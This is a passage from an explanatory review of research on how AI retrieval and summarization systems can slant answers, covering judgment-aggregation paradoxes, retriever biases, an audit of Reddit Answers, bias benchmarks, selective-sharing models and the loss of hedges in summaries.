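A summary with one paragraph per topic could truthfully report that most editorials favour the charge on traffic, on air quality and on shops. Readers would naturally assume that most editorials support the charge, and they would be wrong. (Ostrogorski's paradox can't go as far as the drug reviews, where every source is on the losing side. An opponent of the charge favours it on at most one topic, so five opponents could supply at most five favourable judgments, while majorities on three topics need nine.)

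### Ways out and what they cost

Every consistent procedure gives up at least one of the conditions in the theorems. The main candidates treat the drug reviews very differently.

| Procedure | Answer about the drug | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based: vote on the conditions and derive the conclusion | Use it | The unanimous advice of the reviews |
| Conclusion-based: vote only on the conclusion | Don't use it | Any view on the conditions, and so any reasons |
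| Sequential: decide propositions in order, by majority unless earlier results settle them | Depends on the order | Equal treatment of propositions |
| Distance-based: choose the consistent judgment set closest to the sources overall | Don't use it, with a tie over which condition fails | Independence |
| Unanimity: state only what all sources accept | Don't use it, with nothing on the conditions | Completeness |

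The premise-based procedure is attractive because it gives reasons for its answer. But somebody has to choose the premises, and List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which propositions to treat as premises. One reader may start from the evidence on safety and work towards a recommendation. Another may treat the experts' refusal to recommend the drug as the most certain fact, and conclude that something must be wrong with the drug.

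The order matters even more in a sequential procedure. If the procedure considers the three conditions first, the drug passes all of them and is recommended. If it considers the recommendation first, it rejects the drug. It then accepts that the drug works and is safe, so it must conclude that the price is unreasonable, even though two reviews support the opposite conclusion. If price comes before safety, it must instead conclude that the drug is unsafe. A language model may behave somewhat like this when it writes one sentence after another and tends to keep each new sentence consistent with the earlier ones. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to check whether the order of topics in a prompt changes the conclusion.

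A distance-based procedure picks the consistent answer that has the fewest disagreements with the reviews. An answer that accepts all three conditions and the recommendation differs from each review on two propositions, the recommendation and the condition that review rejects, for a total of 6. An answer that copies any one review matches that review and differs from each of the other two on two conditions, for a total of 4. Every other consistent answer has a higher total. The procedure therefore advises against the drug, but a tie-break determines whether the stated reason is efficacy, safety or price. Two systems with different tie-breaks would give readers incompatible explanations of the same evidence.

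Requiring unanimity is stricter than necessary when there are many sources. List and Pettit report that with k propositions, the output is guaranteed to be consistent if it includes only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of the sources. For the four propositions about the drug, that means more than three quarters, which is all of the reviews if there are three but 76 if there are a hundred. The threshold rises quickly with the number of propositions, and a long report may contain hundreds, which would put it above 99%.

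Dietrich and List show in their 2026 paper that a rule cannot be safe from strategic misreporting if it gives up independence. Suppose the publisher of review 1 wants a premise-based system to reject the drug. If the publisher honestly objects only to efficacy, the system still recommends the drug. If the publisher also claims that the drug is unsafe, the reviews reject safety by two to one and the system no longer recommends it. Publishers who compete for influence over AI answers might well discover such tactics.

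### Numbers, hedges and weaker logics

Numerical claims have the same problem. In an example from Dietrich and List's 2026 paper, three experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly. The median forecasts are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of €2,900 billion, but the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, since €103,000 per worker times 30 million workers is €3,090 billion, while the average GDP forecast is about €3,016 billion. A report that gave the median of each forecast would be faithful to the experts on each line, but its GDP figure would not equal the product of the other two.

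The paper proves that the problem extends beyond medians and averages. When three or more variables are connected, no rule can treat the experts equally, handle each variable separately, always give a consistent result and also meet a few further conditions of fairness and stability. The simplest fix is the premise-based procedure again, which here means aggregating two of the variables and calculating the third. The resulting GDP figure depends on which two variables the system chooses.

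Documents often hedge by stating what may or must be true instead of what is true. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, examine lists that contain only judgments of this kind. They find that dictatorship can still be the only option, even if every judgment is built by applying the same operator repeatedly to one proposition, as in "it must be that it must be that p". They also give an efficient way to run a sequential majority procedure, which avoids dictatorship.

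This has limited bearing on summaries, because few documents stack "must" like this. Ordinary hedges are easier to assess. "Certainly P" and "certainly Q" together entail "certainly both", so the court's paradox survives if every judgment begins with "certainly". "May P" and "may Q" do not entail "may both". For example, a drug may be safe and may work, but doing both may be impossible if any safe dose is too low to have an effect. Rewriting the majority's findings with "may" therefore removes both the contradiction and the basis for a recommendation.

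Porello (2017), in *Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics*, tries changing the logic instead. Each source must still satisfy ordinary logic, but the combined judgments only have to satisfy a weaker logic, which allows fewer inferences. If the weaker logic is suitably chosen, majority voting is always consistent. This is a respectable answer to the mathematical problem, but it's hard to see how it would help the reader of a summary. Someone who reads that the drug works, is safe and has a reasonable price will draw the conclusion that follows in ordinary logic, whatever logic the system used.

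Tolerating an occasional inconsistency doesn't seem to help much either. *Classification aggregation* lists several approximate versions of the impossibility theorems, which cover rules that are consistent on most but not all profiles.

### Do the theorems apply to summarizers?

The theorems apply to any fixed way of getting from a set of inputs to an output, including those that involve no voting. Dietrich and List even count a herd choosing its direction of travel as an example. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) notes that a language model writing a consensus statement applies no explicit and deterministic procedure for combining judgments, so its decision is opaque and probably impossible to reproduce. A model's answer can vary from run to run, but with the random choices held fixed, the same documents give the same answer. The important question is therefore which of the theorems'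 conditions the system breaks.

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) finds that most systems in which several models work on a problem settle it by majority vote, consensus or a judge. A majority vote on the final answer is a conclusion-based procedure, so it can't produce the contradiction, but it ignores the reasoning behind each answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the points where the models' reasoning diverges, because models with similar training can converge on the same mistake. This takes the premises into account, although the paper is about shared error rather than the discursive dilemma.

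Independence is the condition that an ordinary summarizer is most likely to break. When a model reads all the drug reviews together, their shared advice against the drug can affect what it writes about safety or price. The theorems then no longer force it into a contradiction or a dictatorship. The systems most at risk are those that split documents into atomic claims, count the sources for each claim and build an answer from the claims with the most support, because they are designed to handle each claim separately. Such a system is probably more rigorous in most respects than a model that just reads and writes, but it can still produce the drug paradox.

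Many summarizers also break anonymity by giving more weight to sources that are long or come first, but unequal weights may not change the result. If three reviews have weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, any two of them still outvote the third, so every result is the same as with equal weights. Weighted voting on closely connected propositions is reliably consistent only if one source has more than half the weight, which makes that source a dictator whose judgments alone decide every result.

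Real documents rarely take a position on everything. In Ivanovska and Slavkovik's hotel example, none of the six sources gives a view on value for money, so their method lets sources abstain. Allowing abstentions doesn't weaken the impossibility result. As List and Pettit observe, a rule that must handle both tidy and untidy inputs still has to handle the tidy ones, which are enough to cause the problem.

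Allowing the output to take no position on some propositions makes more of a difference, because it gives up completeness. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) works out which rules are possible in that case. The paper is about vague language, with different ways of drawing the line between "bald" and "not bald" in place of judges, but the mathematics is the same. It keeps universal domain, independence and deductive closure. It also requires that the output match the inputs when they are all identical, and that every input can make a difference in at least some case. If the list of propositions is rich enough to include the "and" of any two propositions on it, unanimity is the only rule that meets all these conditions.

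The proof again uses the fact that the overlap of two winning coalitions is also a winning coalition. Without completeness, taking overlaps repeatedly need not lead to a single source. It leads to a fixed group whose members must all agree, and since every source has to matter, that group includes every source. The combined answer therefore accepts a claim only if all the sources accept it. Replacing deductive closure with a mirror-image condition leads to the opposite rule, which accepts any claim that at least one source accepts. This rule resembles a summary that copies claims from every source without attribution, and it asserts both sides of every dispute.

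A summary limited to what all its sources accept would contain little about a contested subject. Most summaries contain much more, so they must break one of the other conditions, presumably independence or deductive closure. A system can easily break deductive closure by leaving out the awkward conclusion. For example, it might report that the drug meets all three conditions without recommending it. Readers can still conclude that the drug should be recommended, and they have no reason to suspect that the reviews concluded otherwise.

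The best way to avoid the contradiction is to report the disagreement. "Two of the three reviews consider the drug safe" describes the reviews, and it is compatible with "none of the reviews recommends it". Such an answer doesn't settle the question, which matters for the later sections on answers that present several positions. It also works only if it includes how many reviews recommend the drug, because the counts for the separate conditions don't show this. If review 1 rejected all three conditions, and reviews 2 and 3 accepted them all and recommended the drug, each condition would still have the support of two reviews out of three, just as it does when no review recommends the drug. The separate counts omit which views occur together in the same source, and checking the individual claims more carefully can't recover that information.

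How often language models make this mistake is unknown. Searches up to December 2026 turned up no direct test of the doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma or Ostrogorski's paradox on language models that summarize documents. Researchers could use the two sets of drug reviews for a fairly simple test. They would write both sets at the same length and in the same tone, ask a system whether doctors should use the drug based on each set, and compare the answers. A system that relies on claim-by-claim support would give the same recommendation both times. The test is worth running both with and without an explicit verdict at the end of each review, because a model might copy a stated verdict without tracking who believes what.

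## How retrieval and ranking choose among acceptable sources

The drug reviews can lead to a contradiction even if the system reads all three. Usually, though, there are far more acceptable documents than a system will read, so a program called a retriever picks a handful. Its choices can unintentionally favour one side of the debate over the car charge.

### Scoring and cutting

Many systems use a dense retriever, which compares texts by meaning instead of by shared words. It works in five steps.

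1. The system splits every document into passages in advance.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning.
3. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a list of the same length.
4. The retriever multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The total is the passage's score.
5. The retriever sorts the passages by score, keeps the top few and discards the rest.

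Older sparse retrievers score a passage by the words it shares with the question. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages and keeps only the highest-ranked ones.

None of these steps explicitly takes viewpoint into account. But a passage's score is a single number that reflects its length, vocabulary and style as well as its subject, and a small difference in score can decide whether the passage makes the cut. Suppose five articles support the car charge, five oppose it, and all ten answer the question equally well, with a score of 0.80. If the supporting articles are more concise and this raises their scores to 0.81, a system that keeps five articles will keep only those. Real scores also vary for other reasons, so a small bonus usually makes one side's articles more likely to be kept but doesn't guarantee it.

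### From a small preference to a majority

Suppose the pool is large and evenly split, but the retriever picks supporting documents 1.5 times as often as opposing ones. Supporting documents then make up 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 60% of the retrieved items. If the system retrieves five items per question, exactly three are supporting 34.6% of the time, four 25.9% of the time and all five 7.8% of the time, so supporting documents are the majority in about 68% of answers. All five are opposing only 1.0% of the time.

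Retrieving more documents brings the proportions in each answer closer to 60–40, so completely one-sided sets become rare. But the favoured side also holds the majority more often, in about 79% of answers with 15 documents and 85% with 25.

These figures are based on independent picks. Similar documents tend to get similar scores, so real retrieved sets are probably lopsided more often, in both directions. The tilt is weaker in a small pool because the favoured side runs out of documents, and a system that retrieves all ten articles can't tilt the set.

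A retriever can favor supporters by 1.5 to 1 without any information about which side a document takes. Suppose it picks formal documents twice as often as informal ones. The city's transport department and its consultants wrote many of the supporting documents, so 80% of those are formal, compared with 20% of the opposing ones. For every hundred documents on each side, the supporters' total weight is 80 × 2 + 20 = 180 and the opponents' is 20 × 2 + 80 = 120, or 1.5 to 1. If the same share of each side's documents were formal, the retriever would favor neither side. If 60% of supporting documents and 40% of opposing ones were formal, supporters would provide 53% of the items and hold the majority in about 56% of answers.

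Other ranking features favor one side in the same way. Ranking by votes or links helps the side more popular with the people who vote and link. A preference for early posts helps the side with a press office, which can publish on the day of the announcement. Hiding each document's stance from the retriever would not remove the slant, because the retriever never used the stance.

Retrieved results can also be lopsided because the collection is, so an experiment on retrievers needs a collection with known proportions. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) uses about 17,000 news articles from AllSides, an organization that labels news by political leaning, with equal numbers from left and right. It also pairs left-leaning and right-leaning queries about the same subject. Any overall imbalance in the results then comes from the retriever or the wording of the query.

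### What dense retrievers score highly

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of documents that both answered a factual question but differed in one other respect. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, had the answer near the beginning, repeated the name of the subject, or spelled it exactly as the question did. For example, for a question about the Iranian architect Seyhun, a page that used that spelling scored higher than one that called him Houshang Seyhoun.

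The preference for short documents probably comes from the way encoders compress text. Some average all the words. As a simplified example, suppose a sentence answering the question would score 0.8 alone, and three sentences of background would score 0.2 each. Together they would score (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.35, even though the answer is still there. This could lower the ranking of balanced articles. If someone asks whether the car charge would speed up buses, a short note that discusses only the faster buses may outrank a long article that also discusses the costs.

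The preferences are much stronger when combined. Fayyaz and colleagues wrote short decoy documents that repeated the subject's name but didn't contain the answer, and paired each with a longer document that had the answer in the middle of unrelated sentences. The eight retrievers tested scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. These documents were artificial, and ordinary ones will rarely combine so many disadvantages.

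In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) later tested six retrievers for the same four preferences. Of the 24 results, one for each preference in each retriever, 21 were statistically significant. The preference for short documents was the strongest. Having a language model reword the questions weakened the preferences overall, but the one for short documents remained the strongest.

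*PosIR* (2026) separates the effect of position from that of length. It finds that most encoders give less weight to the later parts of a document, and increasingly so as documents get longer. One model, NV-Embed-v2, instead gives more weight to the end. If long articles about the car charge explain its aims first and the objections last, a search for objections may miss articles that contain many of them.

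Writing style also affects which sources are retrieved. According to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), earlier research found that dense retrievers favour formal writing. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that all five retrievers it examines favour machine-written passages over human ones in nearly every test. In one widely used benchmark, the machine-written versions are also shorter, so length may explain part of that result. Either way, a campaign that drafts its material with a language model might gain an advantage over one that doesn't.

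Exact matching is probably the preference that matters most in politics, because opposing sides often have different names for the same thing. Someone who asks about "the new car tax" may well retrieve more articles by opponents than someone who asks about "the clean air charge". This is an inference, because Fayyaz and colleagues tested facts such as birth dates and citizenship, on which documents don't take sides. They measured which features affect the score, but not how often those features correlate with a viewpoint in real disputes.

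### The audit of Reddit Answers

The most detailed evidence from a live system is the September 2026 audit of Reddit Answers by Goyal and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the test of six retrievers. They chose 20 Reddit communities where people ask for advice about money, health, law, work and relationships. Ten were large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and ten were smaller, with a median of 210,000. A language model condensed 500 real posts from each community into short questions, 10,000 in total. The researchers ran the questions three times, about five hours apart, and collected the full threads behind the answers, which contained 14.68 million comments.

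The answers varied between runs mostly because the retrieved sources varied. Pairs of runs retrieved exactly the same sources 41.8% of the time for questions from large communities and 24.6% of the time for questions from smaller ones. Even when the sources were the same, answers to questions from smaller communities were nearly identical only 74.8% of the time, a lower share than for large communities.

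Most pairs of answers still covered similar material from run to run. "Nearly identical" required a similarity above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, and the median pair for large communities scored 0.91. However, two texts that give opposite advice on the same subject can also score highly on this kind of measure.

The more important result is which comments the system used every time, because random variation is not a slant. Goyal and colleagues compared the comments that Reddit Answers selected with others in the same thread, so the thread's topic and overall popularity cannot explain the differences. An odds ratio above 1 means that the system selected comments with a given feature more often.

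| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio for selection |
|---|---|
| Higher score within the thread* | 2.88 |
| Contains an external link | 2.25 |
| Replies directly to the post | 1.97 |
| Longer* | 1.79 |
| More formal* | 1.49 |
| More experiential voice* | 0.79 |
| Posted later* | 0.73 |
| Deeper in a chain of replies* | 0.50 |

*For an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely comments differ.

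The median selected comment had a higher score (upvotes minus downvotes) than 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the median unselected comment. Selected comments appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Early comments have more time to collect votes, and those votes make them more visible to later voters.

Experiential voice combines features such as first-person pronouns, the past tense and words about feelings. Comments with more of it were less likely to be selected, as were warm or cheerful comments. Reddit's voters share some of these preferences, which explains about half of the advantage of formal comments and 37% of the disadvantage of experiential ones. When the researchers adjusted for score, position and age, the system still favoured formal comments (odds ratio 1.21) and disfavoured experiential ones (0.86).

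The unadjusted ratio for formality is almost exactly the 1.5 to 1 of the worked example. If supporters of a policy wrote comments one standard deviation more formal than opponents did, and the two sides were otherwise alike, this association would imply roughly a 60–40 split. But one standard deviation is a large gap between two sides, and the adjusted ratio would imply only about 55–45.

Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of the selected ones. Comments that Reddit marks as controversial were also less likely to be selected. Some downvoted comments are rude or plainly wrong, and leaving those out improves an answer. But voters also downvote unpopular opinions, and a system that relies on votes will treat both kinds of comment alike. Readers may then mistake agreement among the selected comments for agreement in the community.

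The choice of communities was uneven as well. A typical answer drew on about seven communities, and only about one in six retrieved posts came from the community where the question originated. For questions from the smaller communities, roughly two thirds of the posts came from larger ones. Goyal and colleagues argue that this didn't happen because other communities had better matches. In a sample of 589 questions, 79.3% had no retrieved post that matched the question more closely than the post it came from. But a language model had written each question from that post, which makes this evidence weaker.

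Rewriting then removed most of the personal voice left after selection. In a sample of 1,000 questions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers. A comment such as "I stopped taking it and felt awful for a month" might become "stopping may make you feel worse". The rewrite may be accurate, but the reader can no longer tell that it rests on one person's experience. Answers by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 to the same questions also contained little first-person language, but those models hardly ever cited Reddit, so we can learn little from the comparison about how they would rewrite personal accounts.

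The audit has two main limits. First, it is observational. Goyal and colleagues could not raise a comment's score while keeping its content the same, and high-scoring, formal comments may be better answers. The findings on visibility, formality and experiential voice did hold when the researchers looked only at direct replies to the post, and in a statistical check for unmeasured causes. Second, the audit found a slant in the kind of testimony in the answers, but did not measure whether Reddit Answers favours the left or the right, or either side of any particular dispute.

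These preferences also do not necessarily apply to other systems. Reddit Answers selected longer comments, while the dense retrievers favoured shorter documents. The difference may arise because choosing comments within a thread is a separate step from finding the thread, and the two steps could even have opposite biases within a single system. An auditor therefore has to measure each system separately, and preferably each step.

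### Vetted collections

One obvious remedy is to remove every biased document from the collection, since the retriever can only choose from what is there. Experiments on this mostly concern social stereotypes, because there is a standard test for them, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). It has multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions don't include enough information to answer them, so the right choice is "unknown", and any other choice may reveal a stereotype.

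*No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024), an early study, varied the share of unfair documents in the collection from zero to 100%. It tested two GPT-4o models and two Llama models on BBQ and two other tasks. A share of 20% was enough to produce biased answers. Removing only the best-known biases from the collection was not enough to prevent bias. For example, GPT-4o's answers about race could still become less fair when unfair material about race was removed but some about nationality remained.

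Surprisingly, even the fully filtered collections often made the models less fair. When predicting students' reading scores, all four models treated boys and girls less fairly with the filtered documents than with no documents. On the other tasks, fairness fell in most categories. Hu and colleagues suggest that documents make a model more confident, so it chooses "unknown" less often and has more opportunities to give a biased answer. Their method may also have contributed, because they made the fair BBQ documents from questions that had definite answers, and a model given ten of those may learn to give a definite answer to the next question.

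Vetting the documents may miss this bias because it could already be in the model, hidden only because the model would otherwise have declined to answer. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, similarly found that all five models they tested refused fewer requests on two tests of bias when given access to Wikipedia alone.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, controlled the mix of documents more closely. Their collection of 64,142 sentences pairs each stereotype, such as "women don't know how to drive", with its reversal, "men don't know how to drive". The bias score is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model gave the stereotyped answer, minus the percentage on which it gave the opposite one, so a score of zero means no bias. The scores below are for gender bias in two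 versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

| Documents available | Smaller model (7B) | Larger model (14B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | −2.4 |
| 100% stereotypes | 24.0 | 4.6 |
| 75% stereotypes | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% stereotypes | 15.4 | −3.1 |
| 25% stereotypes | 11.5 | −5.3 |
| 0% stereotypes | 10.2 | −8.4 |

The answers follow the mix of documents closely, even though the models were warned that the documents might contain stereotypes. An even mix was nearly harmless for the larger model, but it raised the smaller model's score from 10.0 to 15.4, so balancing the collection did not make its answers balanced. The bottom row does not test vetting, because its documents are reversed stereotypes rather than neutral text.

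The choice of retriever also mattered in the experiment. From the same evenly split collection, BM25, a sparse retriever, fetched 46.0% stereotypes, while Contriever, a dense retriever, fetched 59.1%, close to the 60% in the worked example. Yet GPT-3.5 had a higher bias score with BM25's documents (17.4) than with Contriever's (9.8), even though BM25 fetched a smaller share of stereotypes. The order of the documents may be part of the reason, since *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that a document's influence depends on its position in the list and on the model, which limits what correcting retrieval alone can achieve.

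All these experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant documents. Choosing "the girl" over "unknown" is also quite different from summarizing a policy debate. The results show that an answer can be biased even when the collection is clean or balanced, but they don't show how large the problem is in current AI search.

### Genuine results, false conclusions

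Stereotypes are false or unfair, but selection alone can mislead even when every document is sound research. Philosophers of science have studied this more worrying case. In 1954 the US tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized research favourable to smoking. Independent scientists had done some of this research, and the industry only had to pass it on. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls this selective sharing and models it mathematically.

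In the model, scientists compare two options, such as two medical treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse. Those who think B is probably better test it, share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policymakers do no research. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. None of the results are falsified, but the propagandist passes on only those that make B look worse.

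Suppose B works 55% of the time, the only other rate anyone considers is 45%, and twenty scientists each try B on ten patients. About 26% of such studies, or roughly five of the twenty, will make B look worse than A by chance. Suppose those five have four successes each and the other fifteen average six, so that B works for 110 of the 200 patients, the expected 55%. Two policymakers each start out 25% confident in B and update correctly on the real results they read. The one who reads all twenty studies ends up about 95% confident, while the one who reads only the five unfavourable studies ends up about 4% confident.

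Policymakers in the model also hear directly from scientists. With the same numbers, the average results of ten scientists would exactly cancel the propagandist's five studies, and the policymaker would remain 25% confident. Over many rounds, one influence usually outweighs the other. In many of the simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, the scientists converged on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

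The propagandist does best when the difference between the treatments is small, the studies are small and policymakers hear from few scientists. Larger studies are a strong defence. With 100 patients per study, only about 13% of studies would make B look worse, and with 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand would. Adding scientists does not necessarily help, because if policymakers still listen to the same number of them, the extra studies mostly give the propagandist more results unfavourable to B to choose from. Similarly, adding good sources to an AI system's pool may not help if the system still reads only five sources and the ranking is skewed.

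A retriever can slant the evidence without any intent to persuade, because the arithmetic depends only on which results get through. For example, small studies produce more extreme results, and extreme results may attract more links, which could raise their ranking. Weatherall and colleagues tested a version of the model in which a journalist reports only surprising results. Policymakers sometimes accepted the wrong theory, but this depended so much on study size that the researchers considered the results ambiguous. The model also assumes that people take evidence at face value. Someone who knew how the propagandist chose the studies could discount them, but users of AI search rarely know how a system chose its sources.

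Reporting equal numbers of results for each side doesn't prevent slant either. In another version, policymakers get all their information from a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result favouring treatment A and one favouring treatment B in every round. Weatherall and colleagues compared this with reporting two results at random and with reporting everything. The policymakers still moved towards the truth under the fair journalist, because the results favouring B were stronger on average. But their beliefs were never more accurate than under the other two policies, and were often much less accurate, because the journalist paired every result favouring B with one favouring A, even when results favouring A had become rare.

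## How summaries weight and reword the sources they are given

Once the sources have been retrieved, a summarizer may have to cut 8,000 words down to 200. What it keeps, which source it follows and how firmly it states each point can all slant the answer, even if the retrieved sources are balanced.

### What compression drops

A summarizer needs some way to decide what is important, and repetition is an obvious clue. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that uses it explicitly. The system groups matching claims from different documents and gives each group a base score. The score depends partly on how many documents make the claim and partly on how well the passages behind the claim support it. The system then builds the summary one claim at a time. At each step it picks the claim with the highest value of

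base score − 0.5 × similarity to the closest claim already chosen

and it stops when no remaining claim exceeds a threshold. The subtraction keeps the summary from repeating itself.

Choosing facts by how many sources include them is sensible, since a fact that eight reporters include usually matters more than one that a single reporter includes. But it could slant a summary of balanced articles. Suppose ten articles about a city's car charge each give two arguments for it and two against. Every reporter took the supporting arguments from the city's press release, so the same two appear in all ten articles. For the objections, each reporter interviewed different residents, so the articles contain twenty different objections, each appearing only once. If the summary includes only points that appear in several articles, it will give two arguments for the charge and none against, even though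 every article was balanced.

A general-purpose language model has no explicit rule like this, so researchers must infer its habits from its output. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on five datasets, one of them multi-source news. On five-point scales, readers rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, although they found those of GPT and Claude more coherent. In all five datasets, the models followed the order of the source more closely than the human writers did and compressed it less.

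A summary that keeps to its source's order also passes on the source's emphasis. If most articles open with the city's case, a summary that follows their order will too. Liu and colleagues did not measure slant, so this is only a reason to look for it.

### The *Answer Bubbles* audit

The March 2026 *Answer Bubbles* audit by Huang and colleagues measured how live search systems use the pages they cite. It used 1,000 real Google queries on each of eleven topics, such as music, religion and technology. The queries date from around 2018 and are mostly requests for information, so few resemble a question about a disputed policy.

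The audit compared GPT-4o-mini without web access, the same model with OpenAI's web search tool, Google's AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results. Another run with Perplexity's search and a Grok model supported the main findings. Google produced an overview for only 57.8% of the queries, with rates ranging from 84% in business to 32% in travel.

Huang and colleagues studied how AI Overviews and GPT-4o-mini with search used their sources, taking 1,100 queries for each system. They adapted the coverage method that Li and colleagues developed for multi-document summarization. GPT-4o-mini split each answer into about 16 atomic claims, and a classifier checked the claims against overlapping passages of about 100 words from the cited pages. The researchers then compared each page's coverage with the average for all pages cited in the same answer.

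The figures below are these differences in percentage points. A positive number means such pages support more of the answer than its other sources do.

| Type of cited page | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 |
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Negative in tone | −3.7* | −13.8 |
| Positive in tone | +0.4* | +1.1 |
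| Cited first | +1.5 | +3.2 |

*Not statistically significant.

Forums and social media were 22.1 points below average in AI Overviews, the largest shortfall of any category of site. They made up only 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's citations, compared with 8.5% of Google's. Both systems cited Wikipedia more than any other site and relied on it more than on the other pages they cited. Both also favoured pages with causal words such as "because" and words of certainty such as "definitely".

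AI Overviews cited nearly twice as many pages per answer in this sample (5.0 versus 2.7) but used them less evenly, with an Equal Coverage score of 0.177 versus 0.164.

Huang and colleagues interpret the result for long pages as a bias toward sources with more text to extract. Another explanation is that a longer page is likely to cover more separate pieces of information, as *CoverageBench* (2026) notes about its own test collection. Suppose an answer makes 15 claims. A page of 2,000 words contains 12 of them, and a page of 150 words contains three, all of which are also in the long page. Entailment shows only which pages could have supplied a claim, so the long page gets four times the coverage even if the system took those three claims from the short one.

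The categories also overlap, since Wikipedia articles are often long and forum posts are often short, but the audit reports each feature separately. Some downloads also failed, and a scraper that misses the comments on a forum page would make the page look unused. The under-use of forums is probably the safer finding, because these problems would have to account for a 22-point difference. A cleaner test would compare pages of equal length, or count only the claims that a single cited page supports.

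### From quotation to assertion

A summary can turn a reported opinion into a statement of fact in small steps. Suppose an article reports that a traders' association fears takings could fall by a fifth. A summary might say that traders think takings could fall by a fifth, that takings could fall by a fifth, or that they will. The second version omits whose view it is, and the third also omits the uncertainty. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for such changes, with items on whether a summary omits words such as "may" and "suggests" and whether it turns a claim by particular people into a broader consensus.

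A summary becomes slanted when it drops qualifiers mostly from one side's claims. For example, if it changes "the city expects buses to run 10% faster" to "buses will run 10% faster" but keeps "traders fear" in the objection, readers see the forecast as a fact and the objection as a worry.

The *Answer Bubbles* audit reports that hedging falls by 40% to 60% when a system searches the web. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered without search, 1.5% when it searched, and 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews. Huang and colleagues compared the search-based answers with answers from the model's memory, where there is good reason to hedge. They did not compare them with the cited pages, which may have contained few hedges, so the audit does not show that summaries remove hedges from their sources. The 60% figure also compares two different models,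 since AI Overviews come from Gemini.

The audit's table shows that words of certainty also fell, from 1.0% to 0.7% and 0.5%, despite the abstract's claim that confident language survived. They fell proportionally less than tentative words, so the ratio of certain to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49. This shift in style is real but smaller than "60% less hedging" suggests.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, made the missing comparison between a text and its rewritten version. They gave five models (GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, a Gemini 3.1 model, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3) 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports to rewrite. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original. It judged each pair twice, once in each order. People also judged 240 of the pairs. They agreed with one another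 only weakly, but GPT-5.4 mini's judgments were closer to their average than a typical person's were.

When the models simply paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the level of certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. When asked to write in the style of *The New York Times*, Claude and Gemini changed it in about 75% of cases. They tended to replace "our results suggest" with phrases like "scientists have discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original voice and changed less. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

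Claude had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first rewrite. The effect of repeated rewriting matters for research agents in which one component rewrites another's notes. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced these increases but did not eliminate them. The main limitation is that the models rewrote single sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hedged source or a confident one has more influence on a sentence that summarizes both.

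*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined Japanese YouTube videos on medical topics and found that summarizing mainly removed conversational hedges, which left formal hedges relatively more prominent. A summary can therefore look properly cautious after losing most of the speaker's own hesitation. If this carries over to policy debates, a summary is more likely to drop a resident's "I'm not sure, but I think" than an official's "may". The resident would then seem more certain than they were, so losing a hedge does not always help the official side.

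### Changes in tone

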